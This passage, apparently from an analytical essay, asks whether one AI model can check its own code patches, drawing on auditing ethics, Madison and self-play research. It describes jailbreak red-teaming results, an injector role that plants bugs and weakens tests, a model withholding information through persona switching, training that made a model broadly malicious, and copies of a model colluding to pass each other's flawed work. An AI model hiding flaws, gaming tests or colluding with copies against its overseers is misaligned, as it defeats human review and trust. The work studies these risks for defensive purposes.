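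A model family resembles an accounting network. Its models usually have the same developer and often share much of their training data and many of their methods. IESBA counts two offices in the same network as one without requiring proof that they think alike. A shop that followed this example would not accept a smaller model from the proposer's family as an independent critic. That might be overcautious, because two related models could still make quite different mistakes. Unlike the regulators of accounting firms, the shop could measure this by giving both models the same faulty patches.

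Finally, the **developer** is the closest counterpart to a firm in the legal sense, because it trains the models, sells them and has a reputation to protect. Treating the developer as the firm matters most if the concern is about interests. For example, a developer might reward all its models during training for finishing tasks quickly, which could give otherwise different models the same tendency to approve work. A customer who wanted to guard against this would buy the critic from a different developer than the proposer.

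Even that has limits, because a rule about who did the work doesn't guard against errors common to a whole profession. Two unconnected accounting firms may employ people who learned from the same textbooks and make the same mistake about patents. Under the ethics code this is not self-review, because neither firm is evaluating its own judgment. Likewise, two developers may train their models on much the same public software, in which programmers often leave out ownership checks. The critic would then pass all of IESBA's tests and still overlook the missing line.

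If the worry is a repeated mistake, the model's weights seem the right minimum boundary for a "self". Two runs of one model should count as one self, and related models should count as separate only if measurements show that they miss different things. If the worry is a tendency that the developer trained into its products, the developer is the better boundary. A review by the same model can still have value under either boundary. The IESBA ethics code treats a self-review threat as something to evaluate, and the factors it lists include how subjective the judgment is and how far the audit will rely on the result. The invoice page is a fairly mild case on the first factor, because anyone can test whether the page refuses a stranger's request. A reviewer has much more room to be lenient when judging whether a warning message is clear enough. The second factor is worse for the shop if the critic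 is the only check on the patch before it reaches customers.

How much the critic may overlap with the author therefore depends largely on the job the shop gives it. If the patch will later go through a programmer or another kind of check, the critic is like a quality reviewer inside a firm, and auditing's practice suggests that some overlap is tolerable. If the critic's approval is final, it is more like an audit opinion, which outsiders rely on. A leak of customers' invoices would harm people who had no say in how the shop reviews its software, which is a reason to treat the page as the ethics code treats a listed company and get the approval from a different source.

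Every safeguard available to ordinary audit clients has some counterpart in software. The shop can use a different model to write the patch, or have a person who took no part in the work review it. A test that tries to open a stranger's invoice can serve as clearance from an outside authority, provided the proposer did not decide what the test should check. Auditing's exception for advice also applies, so the critic may suggest the missing line. But if the critic writes the new version, it becomes the proposer, and if it then approves that version, it is reviewing its own work.

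### Madison and auditing compared

Auditing gives a clear reason to reject the unity argument's demand for opposed interests. ACCA's rulebook describes the objectivity expected of auditors as judgment free from bias, conflicts of interest and undue influence. Suppose a company paid its auditor a bonus for every error found. The accounting profession would consider this a self-interest threat, though Madison might have welcomed it for giving the auditor a personal motive to use her powers. The profession's concern is that the bonus would also give her a reason to report errors that aren't there. A team that rewards its critic for every objection runs the same risk of false alarms.

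A defender of the unity argument can replace the demand for rivalry with auditing's rule that a check is unreliable if the checker belongs to the same self as the proposer. Like the blind-spot version of the argument, this version doesn't rely on interests, and it supports a weaker conclusion. One model in both roles may still provide a check, but an outsider has less reason to trust it. How much less depends on whether the model, as critic, repeats the mistakes it made as proposer.

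The two institutions therefore differ over what they fear and, as a consequence, over what has to be separate:

| | Madison's separation of powers | Auditing's rule on self-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure feared** | One department takes over the powers of another | A firm does not properly evaluate a judgment it made earlier |
| **Unit that must be distinct** | The persons who hold the offices, with a separate will in each department | The firm and its whole network for the audit; the individual for quality review inside the firm |
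| **Is rivalry needed?** | Yes, to make up for the lack of better motives | No; a personal stake in the result is a threat of its own |
| **Remedy** | Separate appointment, independent pay, and a veto with a motive to use it | For public interest entities, a ban on services that might create the threat; for other clients, safeguards such as separate staff or an uninvolved reviewer |

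## Whether the same weights can pursue opposed objectives

Auditing shows that a check can work without rivalry. But the unity argument also implies that a single model could not be its own rival even if a developer wanted it to be, because a model that holds both roles can have only one interest. Training experiments can test part of this claim, since the developer chooses what to reward in each role.

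A role objective is whatever someone instructs a role to bring about or rewards it for bringing about. Two roles have opposed objectives when success for one is failure for the other. If one set of weights can learn to pursue both, then a system that uses the same weights for both roles is not limited to a single objective. Even so, neither objective might amount to an interest.

### One network on both sides of the board

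In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. The best-known example, AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights, but no human games to learn from (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

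The network takes a board position and produces a probability m for every move and a number v, its estimate of the result. A search procedure then runs 800 simulations from that position, guided by m and v, and returns a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero picks moves from π for both players until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a draw. The training program then changes the weights θ to reduce

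(z − v)² − π · log m + c‖θ‖²

The squared term brings the estimate closer to the real result, the middle term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large.

One network can play both sides because its input shows whose turn it is. AlphaZero presents the board from the point of view of the player to move, with that player's pieces on one set of grids and the opponent's on another. A further grid gives the player's colour. The same weights therefore favour moves that help White on one turn and moves that help Black on the next. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, generated its practice games with the best version so far and switched to a newer version only if the newer one won by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped this step for AlphaZero and always used the latest weights for both players.

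After 44 million practice games, the chess version of AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. The shogi version lost eight of 100 games to the champion program Elmo. If the shared weights had led the two sides to cooperate, for instance by letting White win, AlphaZero would have learned to lose with Black, but it didn't lose to Stockfish with either colour.

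AlphaZero clearly shows that one set of weights can pursue opposed objectives, but it had two advantages that an AI code reviewer usually lacks. First, the rules of chess determine who won, whereas a patch can pass every test and still be unsafe. Second, AlphaZero's search finds good moves for whichever player is to move, and the network learns by imitating the search. A language model typically trains without such a search, so any opposition between its roles has to come from the rewards.

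### Why opposite rewards need not cancel

If the critic gains exactly what the proposer loses, their rewards add up to zero. Whether training one set of weights on both rewards can still achieve anything depends on how the developer computes the change to the weights.

Let J_P be the proposer's expected reward and J_C = −J_P the critic's. Both rewards depend on how the model behaves in each role. Write θ_P for the weights as the proposer uses them and θ_C for the weights as the critic uses them, even though both are the same numbers θ. The usual method moves θ in the direction

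∂J_P/∂θ_P + ∂J_C/∂θ_C, with θ_P = θ_C = θ

Each of these gradients measures how fast one role's reward would rise if the weights changed slightly in that role only, while the other role's behaviour stayed fixed. In a language model, the training program raises or lowers the probability of each piece of text according to the reward of the role that wrote it. So a win for the proposer never makes the critic's verdict more probable.

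If the developer added the two roles' rewards together and differentiated the sum through both roles, the model would learn nothing, because the sum is zero whatever the weights are and so its gradient is zero too. If the developer instead gave both roles the same reward and differentiated it through both, the roles would learn to cooperate in raising it.

### An inspection game

A small game shows how much this matters. The proposer hides a flaw in a patch with probability p, and the critic inspects the patch with probability q. The proposer wins a point if a flaw escapes inspection, or if the critic wastes an inspection on a sound patch. Otherwise the proposer loses a point, and the critic always receives the opposite of the proposer's reward:

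| Proposer's reward | Critic inspects | Critic does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch has a hidden flaw** | −1 | +1 |
| **Patch is sound** | +1 | −1 |

The proposer's expected reward is J_P = (2p − 1)(1 − 2q), and the critic's is J_C = −J_P. The gradient of J_P with respect to p is 2(1 − 2q), and the gradient of J_C with respect to q is 2(2p − 1).

Suppose the proposer hides flaws with probability p = 0.8 and the critic inspects with probability q = 0.4. The gradients are then 0.4 on p and 1.2 on q, so training makes the proposer hide flaws a little more often and the critic inspect a lot more often. Once q passes 0.5, the proposer does better by not hiding flaws, so p starts to fall. With small steps, the two probabilities circle around 0.5, the point at which neither role can gain by changing its own behaviour.

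If both roles instead receive the proposer's reward, the gradient on p is still 0.4, but the gradient on q becomes −1.2, so the critic learns to inspect less. Training ends with a flaw in every patch and no inspections. Giving both roles the critic's reward does not help much either, because from the same starting point, the proposer learns to plant a flaw in every patch for the critic to find.

The result of cooperation depends on what the shared reward measures. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two agents to cooperate, with a reward for responses that are safe but do not refuse harmless requests.

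All these calculations assume that the model can distinguish its two roles. If it can't, it must behave the same way in both, so p and q are a single number x. The proposer's reward then pushes x by 2(1 − 2x) and the critic's by 2(2x − 1). These pushes cancel at every value of x. At x = 0.8, for example, they are −1.2 and +1.2. The same weights can therefore pursue opposed objectives only if the model receives a signal that identifies its role and each role has a separate reward.

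Even with a role signal, some weights will affect both roles, so training one role can disturb the other. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the proposer would do better to hide fewer flaws, with a gradient of −0.4, while the critic would do better to inspect more, with a gradient of 1.2. A weight that raises p and q equally receives a net gradient of 0.8, so training increases it. This makes the critic inspect more, but it also makes the proposer hide more flaws, which works against the proposer's objective.

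An opposed reward doesn't guarantee that the critic will keep inspecting, either. With these rewards, the critic gains from inspecting only while more than half of the patches have flaws. In the *SecReason* tests on CWEval, no model's working programs were insecure that often, so the critic would learn to stop inspecting. To prevent this, a developer would have to penalize a missed flaw more than a wasted inspection.

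### Debates between copies of one model

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested checking AI systems by training two agents through self-play on a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements. A person then judges which agent gave the most true, useful information.

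Debate is meant to help a judge with questions too hard to judge directly. Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class. In an early experiment on images of handwritten digits, agents competed to convince a classifier that was given only four or six pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six.

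*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs more exactly. One debater receives the probability that the verifier accepts the claim, and the other receives one minus that probability. Because the payoffs always add up to one, their sum has no gradient here either, so training has to credit each debater for its own statements. In a valid protocol of this kind, the debater arguing for the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing time.

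Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained language models to debate questions about long texts. The training data came from self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. Other language models acted as judges, and they answered more accurately when the debaters had been optimised to win. Training "consultants" to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

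The comparison is some of the best evidence for Madison's view that rivalry can be useful, because both groups learned to persuade but only the debaters faced a rival. It also shows that a developer can produce useful rivals through self-play. But a debater argues for the side it is given, and the experiment measured how well the judges did, not whether the debaters cared about winning after the debate.

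### Shared weights in games and attacks

More recent experiments train a single language model directly on opposite rewards. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), each model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a negotiation game. The system prompt sets the model's role, and the training program applies each player's reward only to that player's turns. After training on all three games, the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

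Crediting each role separately was not enough to keep the training stable. Without a further correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning in writing. Their responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The correction is to keep a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and to judge every result against it:

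b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

R is the reward, α sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the number the training program uses in place of R. Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of games and loses the rest, with rewards of +1 and −1. The average reward is then 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. A win counts as 0.6 for the first player but 1.4 for the second, because winning from the weaker position is stronger evidence of how well the model played. With this correction, the responses kept a stable length and the average score on the reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

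A similar method can train a model to resist harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model is both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to make it look innocent, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate classifier judges the exchange. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Each role also gets smaller rewards that are not opposed, such as one for using the right format.

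Self-RedTeam also rescales the attacker's and defender's rewards separately, which Liu and colleagues found critical for a single model to learn from opposite signals. On WildJailbreak, a test of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell from 74.2% to 37.2% after Self-RedTeam training. It fell only to 50.5% when they trained the model as a defender alone, on a fixed set of attacks.

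The attacker improved as well. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't change used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. Evidently neither role settled into a fixed routine, since each had to keep adapting to the other.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of Self-RedTeam, the defender answers every request safely if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither role can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero, so the defender can always avoid a negative score by refusing. If some request still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could gain by switching to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. However, the answers are only safe according to the scoring model, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

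*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses the same basic design, with an outside judge that scores each response from 1 to 5 and turns the score into complementary rewards for attack and defence. It describes the shared weights as pulled toward both rewards at once. With equal weighting, this can work only if each reward applies only to its own role, because complementary rewards add up to a constant, which gives the model nothing to learn.

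### Whether shared weights make worse opponents

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) doubt that one model should play both attacker and defender. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, they argue that shared weights can entangle the two objectives and let training for one role affect the other. The attacker might also learn to refuse to write attacks, because the defender learns to refuse. In their view, a model that can write harmful attacks under the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

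The AdvGame system therefore trains two separate models. It also drops the zero-sum reward, which would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish instead of a helpful answer or a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

AdvGame's main version did much better than Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, as the attack success rates on three safety tests show:

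| System | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, main version | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | Separate | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The main version of AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways besides using separate models, so these results are weaker evidence for separate models than they appear. Its judge compares two outputs instead of giving each a numerical score, and it generates its training examples from a running average of recent weights. The version with numerical scores is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, and it leads by less than two points on HarmBench. Its lead on WildJailbreak is much larger, but it also uses a different reward,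 so separate weights may not explain the whole lead. Without averaged weights, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, despite still using separate models.

Paulus and colleagues make a plausible case that sharing weights has a drawback, but these results don't isolate the effect of sharing. On Llama 3.1, AdvGame beat Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but did worse on DAN, where its attack success rate was 42.0%, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. A fair test would use the same rewards, judge and training method for both designs, and vary only whether the two roles share weights.

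### One model that plants and repairs bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the web shop's problem, in which one model works under two prompts. As the injector, it breaks working software and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. As the solver, it tries to repair the software, using the test requirements that the injector removed as its instructions.

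The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds. For a valid bug that the solver repairs sometimes but not always, the injector earns 1 − 1.8s. If the solver succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, the injector earns 0.55 and the solver averages −0.5. If it succeeds in three quarters, the injector earns −0.35 and the solver averages 0.5.

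The two roles are opposed within this range, but their rewards don't add to zero, and at the extremes they no longer conflict in the same way. The injector loses 0.8 points for a bug that the solver never repairs, so both roles lose. This penalty keeps the injector from setting impossible tasks.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. The trained model also beat a version that learned from problems with human-written descriptions and tests. However, the opposed rewards seem to have contributed little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the injector only for producing valid bugs, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single solve rate is too noisy for the injector to learn much from. The constant supply of new bugs probably mattered more, since training on a fixed collection from earlier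 runs worked less well.

Opposed rewards helped more in AdvGame. When the attacker learned only the required output format and never got better at attacking, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the main version. Opposed rewards can therefore improve a checker, but a developer can't assume they will.

Wei and colleagues want the injector to oppose the solver enough to produce useful bugs, but not to pursue its objective too well. A clever injector could write a test that fails at random, at whatever rate earns the most reward, and the solver could neither fix the test nor learn from it. The injector could also keep producing one narrow kind of problem and adjust only the difficulty. The researchers therefore recommend tying the injector to real software and keeping it close to its original instructions.

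In code review, a developer who trains the proposer to slip flaws past the critic also trains the shared model to hide flaws, and the web shop would then use the same weights to write its invoice page. Paulus and colleagues' worry about a defender that knows how to attack applies here too. Rewarding the critic for finding flaws in ordinary patches, without rewarding the proposer for hiding them, avoids this danger.

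### Whether the opposition outlasts the game

A defender of the unity argument can accept these results and still deny that the roles have opposed interests. AlphaZero plays against itself, but there is no reason to think it favours White or Black outside the game. If an interest has to extend beyond the situations the role was trained in, then opposition that exists only within a rewarded game isn't a conflict of interests. The model has two objectives because a developer set up two rewards, and it may have no interest in achieving either.

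What AlphaZero learned was specific to its game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, but this is a limit on skill, and the chess network was not trained on Go. Language models can carry more from one task to another. In the SPIRAL experiments, Liu and colleagues found that models worked through cases one by one in 72% of late games and 71% of maths solutions, but calculated expected values in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions. Some habits of reasoning therefore carried over to maths, although the experiment did not test whether opposition between roles did.

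The best reply to the objection is that Madison also described officials' motives as coming partly from their office. His own scheme would fail if motives had to be independent of the office to count. It seems unfair to require a critic to oppose bad patches outside its role when nobody requires a president to have the same motives outside the office.

The reply refutes the claim that one holder must have one objective, but a president and a critic still differ in an important way. A president brings ambition to the office, and it can move him to resist an encroachment that nobody foresaw. A critic has only what training put into its weights, and that may not cover a kind of flaw that never came up in training. The shop needs a critic that opposes the proposer on unfamiliar flaws in the patches it reviews, even if the two agree elsewhere.

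Liu and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter defender against attack methods from outside the training game, and found that its defence carried over much better to some than to others. The success rate of PAIR, which keeps refining a single request, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

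Whether the web shop's critic works against the proposer's mistakes depends largely on how the developer trained the model before selling it. If the developer rewarded the critic for finding missing ownership checks and similar flaws, the shop's review prompt can draw on a trained tendency to catch them. Without that training, the shop can only instruct the model to look for flaws, because a prompt doesn't reward it for finding them. Even a well-trained critic will keep any tendencies that the rewards didn't change, and the proposer will share them.

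## Dispositions that persist when the role changes

A model might keep a disposition to trust code with tidy comments even when its proposer and critic roles have opposed rewards. That disposition is an interest only if it steadily pushes toward some outcome, such as getting patches merged. Whether the proposer and the critic share an interest therefore depends on which dispositions survive a change of role, and on what in the system would have the interest.

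### Weights, conversations and threads

In the unity argument, each set of weights is one holder of interests, so a model that does both jobs is a single holder. Philosophers who ask what people are talking to when they use a chatbot often count differently. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. "Quasi" sets aside whether these are real mental states, much as the working sense of "interest" sets aside feelings. He ties the quasi-agent to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or to a piece of hardware.

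*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how these options arise. The virtual instance view identifies the individual with the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. If the individual were instead the hardware that runs the model, many individuals could contribute to a single conversation at different stages. A harder case is a service that switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model. The virtual instance view counts two individuals, while Chalmers's thread view counts one because the second model takes over the conversation from the first. *Where is the Mind?* sides with the virtual instance view even in this case.

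For the web shop, the number of holders depends on how it runs the review:

| What holds the interest | Same model, same conversation | Same model, fresh context | Different model takes over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | One holder | One holder | Two holders |
| **Virtual instance** | One holder | Two holders | Two holders |
| **Thread** | One holder | Two holders | One holder |

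If Chalmers is right, a fresh context gives the shop two holders, and the unity argument's third premise is false. But the review may still lack opposed interests, because both quasi-agents would share any lasting tendency the model has to get code merged, like a senator and a president from the same party. The thread view also gives an odd result in the last column, because a second company's model would count as the same holder as the author, even though its training might lead it to object when the first model would not.

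*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog essay, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, what experience is like from the inside. That omission may matter for whether a model has a mind, but it matters less here, because a tendency to approve patches would spoil a review whether or not the model experienced anything.

### The character and whatever is behind it

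Another candidate is the character that the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues (2023). A language model first learns to predict text. To predict what people and fictional characters will write, it has to learn to simulate them. Later training refines one character, the helpful Assistant. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing goals to the model itself, but they think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

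In a coding tool, the Assistant character is normally both proposer and critic. The review prompt changes the character's task but may not change its traits. Marks and colleagues cite research that located traits such as flattery in a model's internal activity and found that both system prompts and training could strengthen or weaken them. A developer might therefore be able to use a prompt to make the critic less agreeable than the proposer. Drexler has similarly suggested that developers might prompt a single model to simulate "diverse, transient agents" as needed.

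A change of character helps less if the model has goals of its own behind the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this:

- On the **operating system** view, the model has no goals. It runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. A critic with a different character could then have different interests from the proposer.
- On the **shoggoth** view, named after an alien creature that cartoonists draw wearing a friendly mask, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. A different character would be another mask, and both roles would share whatever was behind it.
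- On the **router** view, the model has learned a simple mechanism for choosing characters, and this mechanism can serve a goal that no character has.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob wouldn't be lying, but the system would still be withholding information it could have given. Similarly, a critic could pass the invoice page because the model was playing a programmer who had never heard of ownership checks. This is only a thought experiment, but it means the shop can't rely on a critic's apparent honesty to get all the information the model could give.

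### A preference that appears in another role

Marks and colleagues don't know which view is right, but they tested whether the Assistant's preferences show up when the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. The user would ask for a dice probability if it came up heads, or for help poisoning a city's water supply if tails. The text broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

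The researchers repeated the test with 50 messages. They paired each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids, and swapped which task went with heads. The model systematically gave the preferred task better odds. Before Assistant training, the model typically gave each result about 50%.

The preference came from training the Assistant but appeared in text attributed to someone else, which is good evidence that a disposition can persist when the role changes. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. Under any of these explanations, a critic could share the proposer's preferences even if its prompt gave it a different character.

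The experiment is weaker evidence that the model has an interest in the outcome. Completing a sentence about a coin is very different from steering a real project. The tasks were also extreme, and a strong aversion to mass poisoning doesn't imply that a model prefers its own patches. Trained dispositions also don't appear in every context. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook.

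Some dispositions that cross roles have nothing to do with outcomes. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. A critic that has to answer "approve" or "reject" could have a similar bias, which would affect its verdict on the invoice page even if the model had no stake in the page.

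### When training for one role changes the other

Training a model for one role can also change its dispositions in another. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious person is more likely than a helpful one to slip a vulnerability into someone's program, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

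If they are right, a developer who rewards the proposer for hiding flaws could make the critic malicious as well as making the proposer good at hiding them, even if the developer rewarded the critic only for honest reviews. The opposed rewards would then have given both roles the same disposition.

The wording of the training prompts can prevent much of this. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had users explicitly request it, the model didn't become broadly malicious. Writing insecure code on request is a sign of obedience rather than malice. Wei and colleagues' bug injector had explicit instructions to break the software, so its training resembled this safer version. A proposer that hides flaws in patches that are supposed to be sound would be closer to the version that made the model broadly malicious.

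### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their method:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any output that contains something other than numbers and separators.
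3. A student model trains on the remaining lists but never receives the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Traits passed mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers contain a trace of the teacher's disposition that only models with similar weights tend to pick up.

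Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the grid of original weights, B and A are two thinner grids learned in training, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r is the width of the thin grids and limits how complicated the correction can be. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to learn instead of 16 million. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

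The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always under a system prompt that identified the model as Qwen. At rank 32, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt, 19.9% when the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, and 12.9% when there was no prompt. The baseline was 8.9%. In similar tests with other animals, switching off the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

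These experiments don't test one model in two roles, because the student acquires the trait by training on the teacher's output, whereas a critic only reads the proposer's patch, which doesn't change its weights. A model that reviews itself already has the proposer's dispositions in its weights, so no hidden channel is required. The original finding matters more to a company that buys a second model as its critic. If that model's developer trained it on text from the proposer, it might have picked up traits that no filter would detect, though the results of Nief and colleagues suggest this is far from certain.

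The wolf experiment does show that the same weights can produce different dispositions under different prompts. The trait was in the student's weights throughout, but it was much weaker under a different prompt. The web shop's two prompts might therefore bring out different tendencies. But if both begin with the same sentence about the model's name and maker, they might bring out the same tendency, even if the rest is completely different.

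### A prisoner's dilemma against one's twin

Shared dispositions could let two instances act together without exchanging a word. The usual illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between identical players. Suppose two instances, A and B, each review a flawed patch by the other, and each has an interest only in its own score. The table gives A's score first:

| | B passes A's patch | B reports the flaw |
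|---|---|---|
| **A passes B's patch** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports the flaw** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B passes A's patch, A scores 5 by reporting and 3 by passing. If B reports, A scores 1 by reporting and 0 by passing. Reporting is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so ordinary players would both report. That suits the shop, but each instance scores 1 when both could have scored 3 by passing.

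But if A and B run on the same weights with the same instructions, whatever leads A to a decision will probably lead B to the same one. If they are certain to match, either both get 3 or both get 1, and a player that takes this into account will pass the flawed patch.

They don't have to match every time. Let c be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. A's expected scores are

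passing: 3c

reporting: c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 4c

Passing is better if c is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, A should consider only what its choice can bring about. A can't influence B, so it should report no matter how similar the two are. According to evidential decision theory, A should also treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do, so it should pass if the two are similar enough. Whether two copies of a model cooperate might therefore depend on which way of reasoning they learned in training.

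Training can also determine whether the copies pass or report each other, without any such reasoning. Let p be the probability that A passes and q the probability that B does. If the training program credits A only with its own score and treats B's behaviour as fixed, the gradient on p is −(1 + q), which is always negative, so A learns to report. If the program instead takes into account that both instances pass with the same probability x, each expects a score of 1 + 3x − x². This rises until x reaches 1, so the copies learn to pass everything. The usual self-play method credits each role separately, so it would train the copies to report each other.

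A real proposer and critic are less alike than the twins because they have different instructions and tasks. To cooperate in this way, the critic would have to aim to get the patch accepted, infer that a copy of itself probably wrote it, and expect the copy to reason as it does. A simple tendency to approve would require none of this. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) provides some evidence on the second condition. It found that language models can tell which family another model belongs to, and that they recognise their own family better than others. When they knew which model they were dealing with, they sometimes adapted, for example by tailoring their answers to a particular judge. Twins would need this ability, but adapting to a judge is not the same as sacrificing one's own score for a copy.

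### Whether AI systems would collude

Collusion occurs when AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Many people who worry about it have much more capable systems in mind than a code reviewer. Drexler maintains that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that are natural to implement. It becomes harder when there are more systems, when any one of them can expose the others, and when they have different histories and opposed objectives. It also becomes harder when they have few ways to communicate, make single decisions instead of a long series, and know little about the wider situation. He claims only that some such arrangements would work, so one that fails doesn't refute him.

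Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expects such arrangements to fail against highly capable systems. If twenty systems far more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to suppose people could get them to betray one another. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if they would too. Two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to refuse, but he thinks current methods are far from able to set goals that precisely. He accepts that weaker systems might not cooperate, but doubts they could do enough to stop stronger ones from causing a catastrophe.

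One participant in the dispute takes a middle position, arguing that careful design and a large ensemble can make collusion very unlikely. In an unconstrained game between two players, such as a debate, the same participant expects collusion to become almost certain as the systems approach superintelligence. A proposer and a critic are two players, so this view implies a greater risk of collusion in self-review than in Drexler's larger systems.

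Running one model in both roles meets only some of Drexler's conditions. A fresh context limits communication, the critic makes a single decision, and one objection is enough to stop the patch. But there are only two instances, and they have the same training history. Drexler says that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. He also includes proposers and critics among the roles that call for systems that aren't copies.

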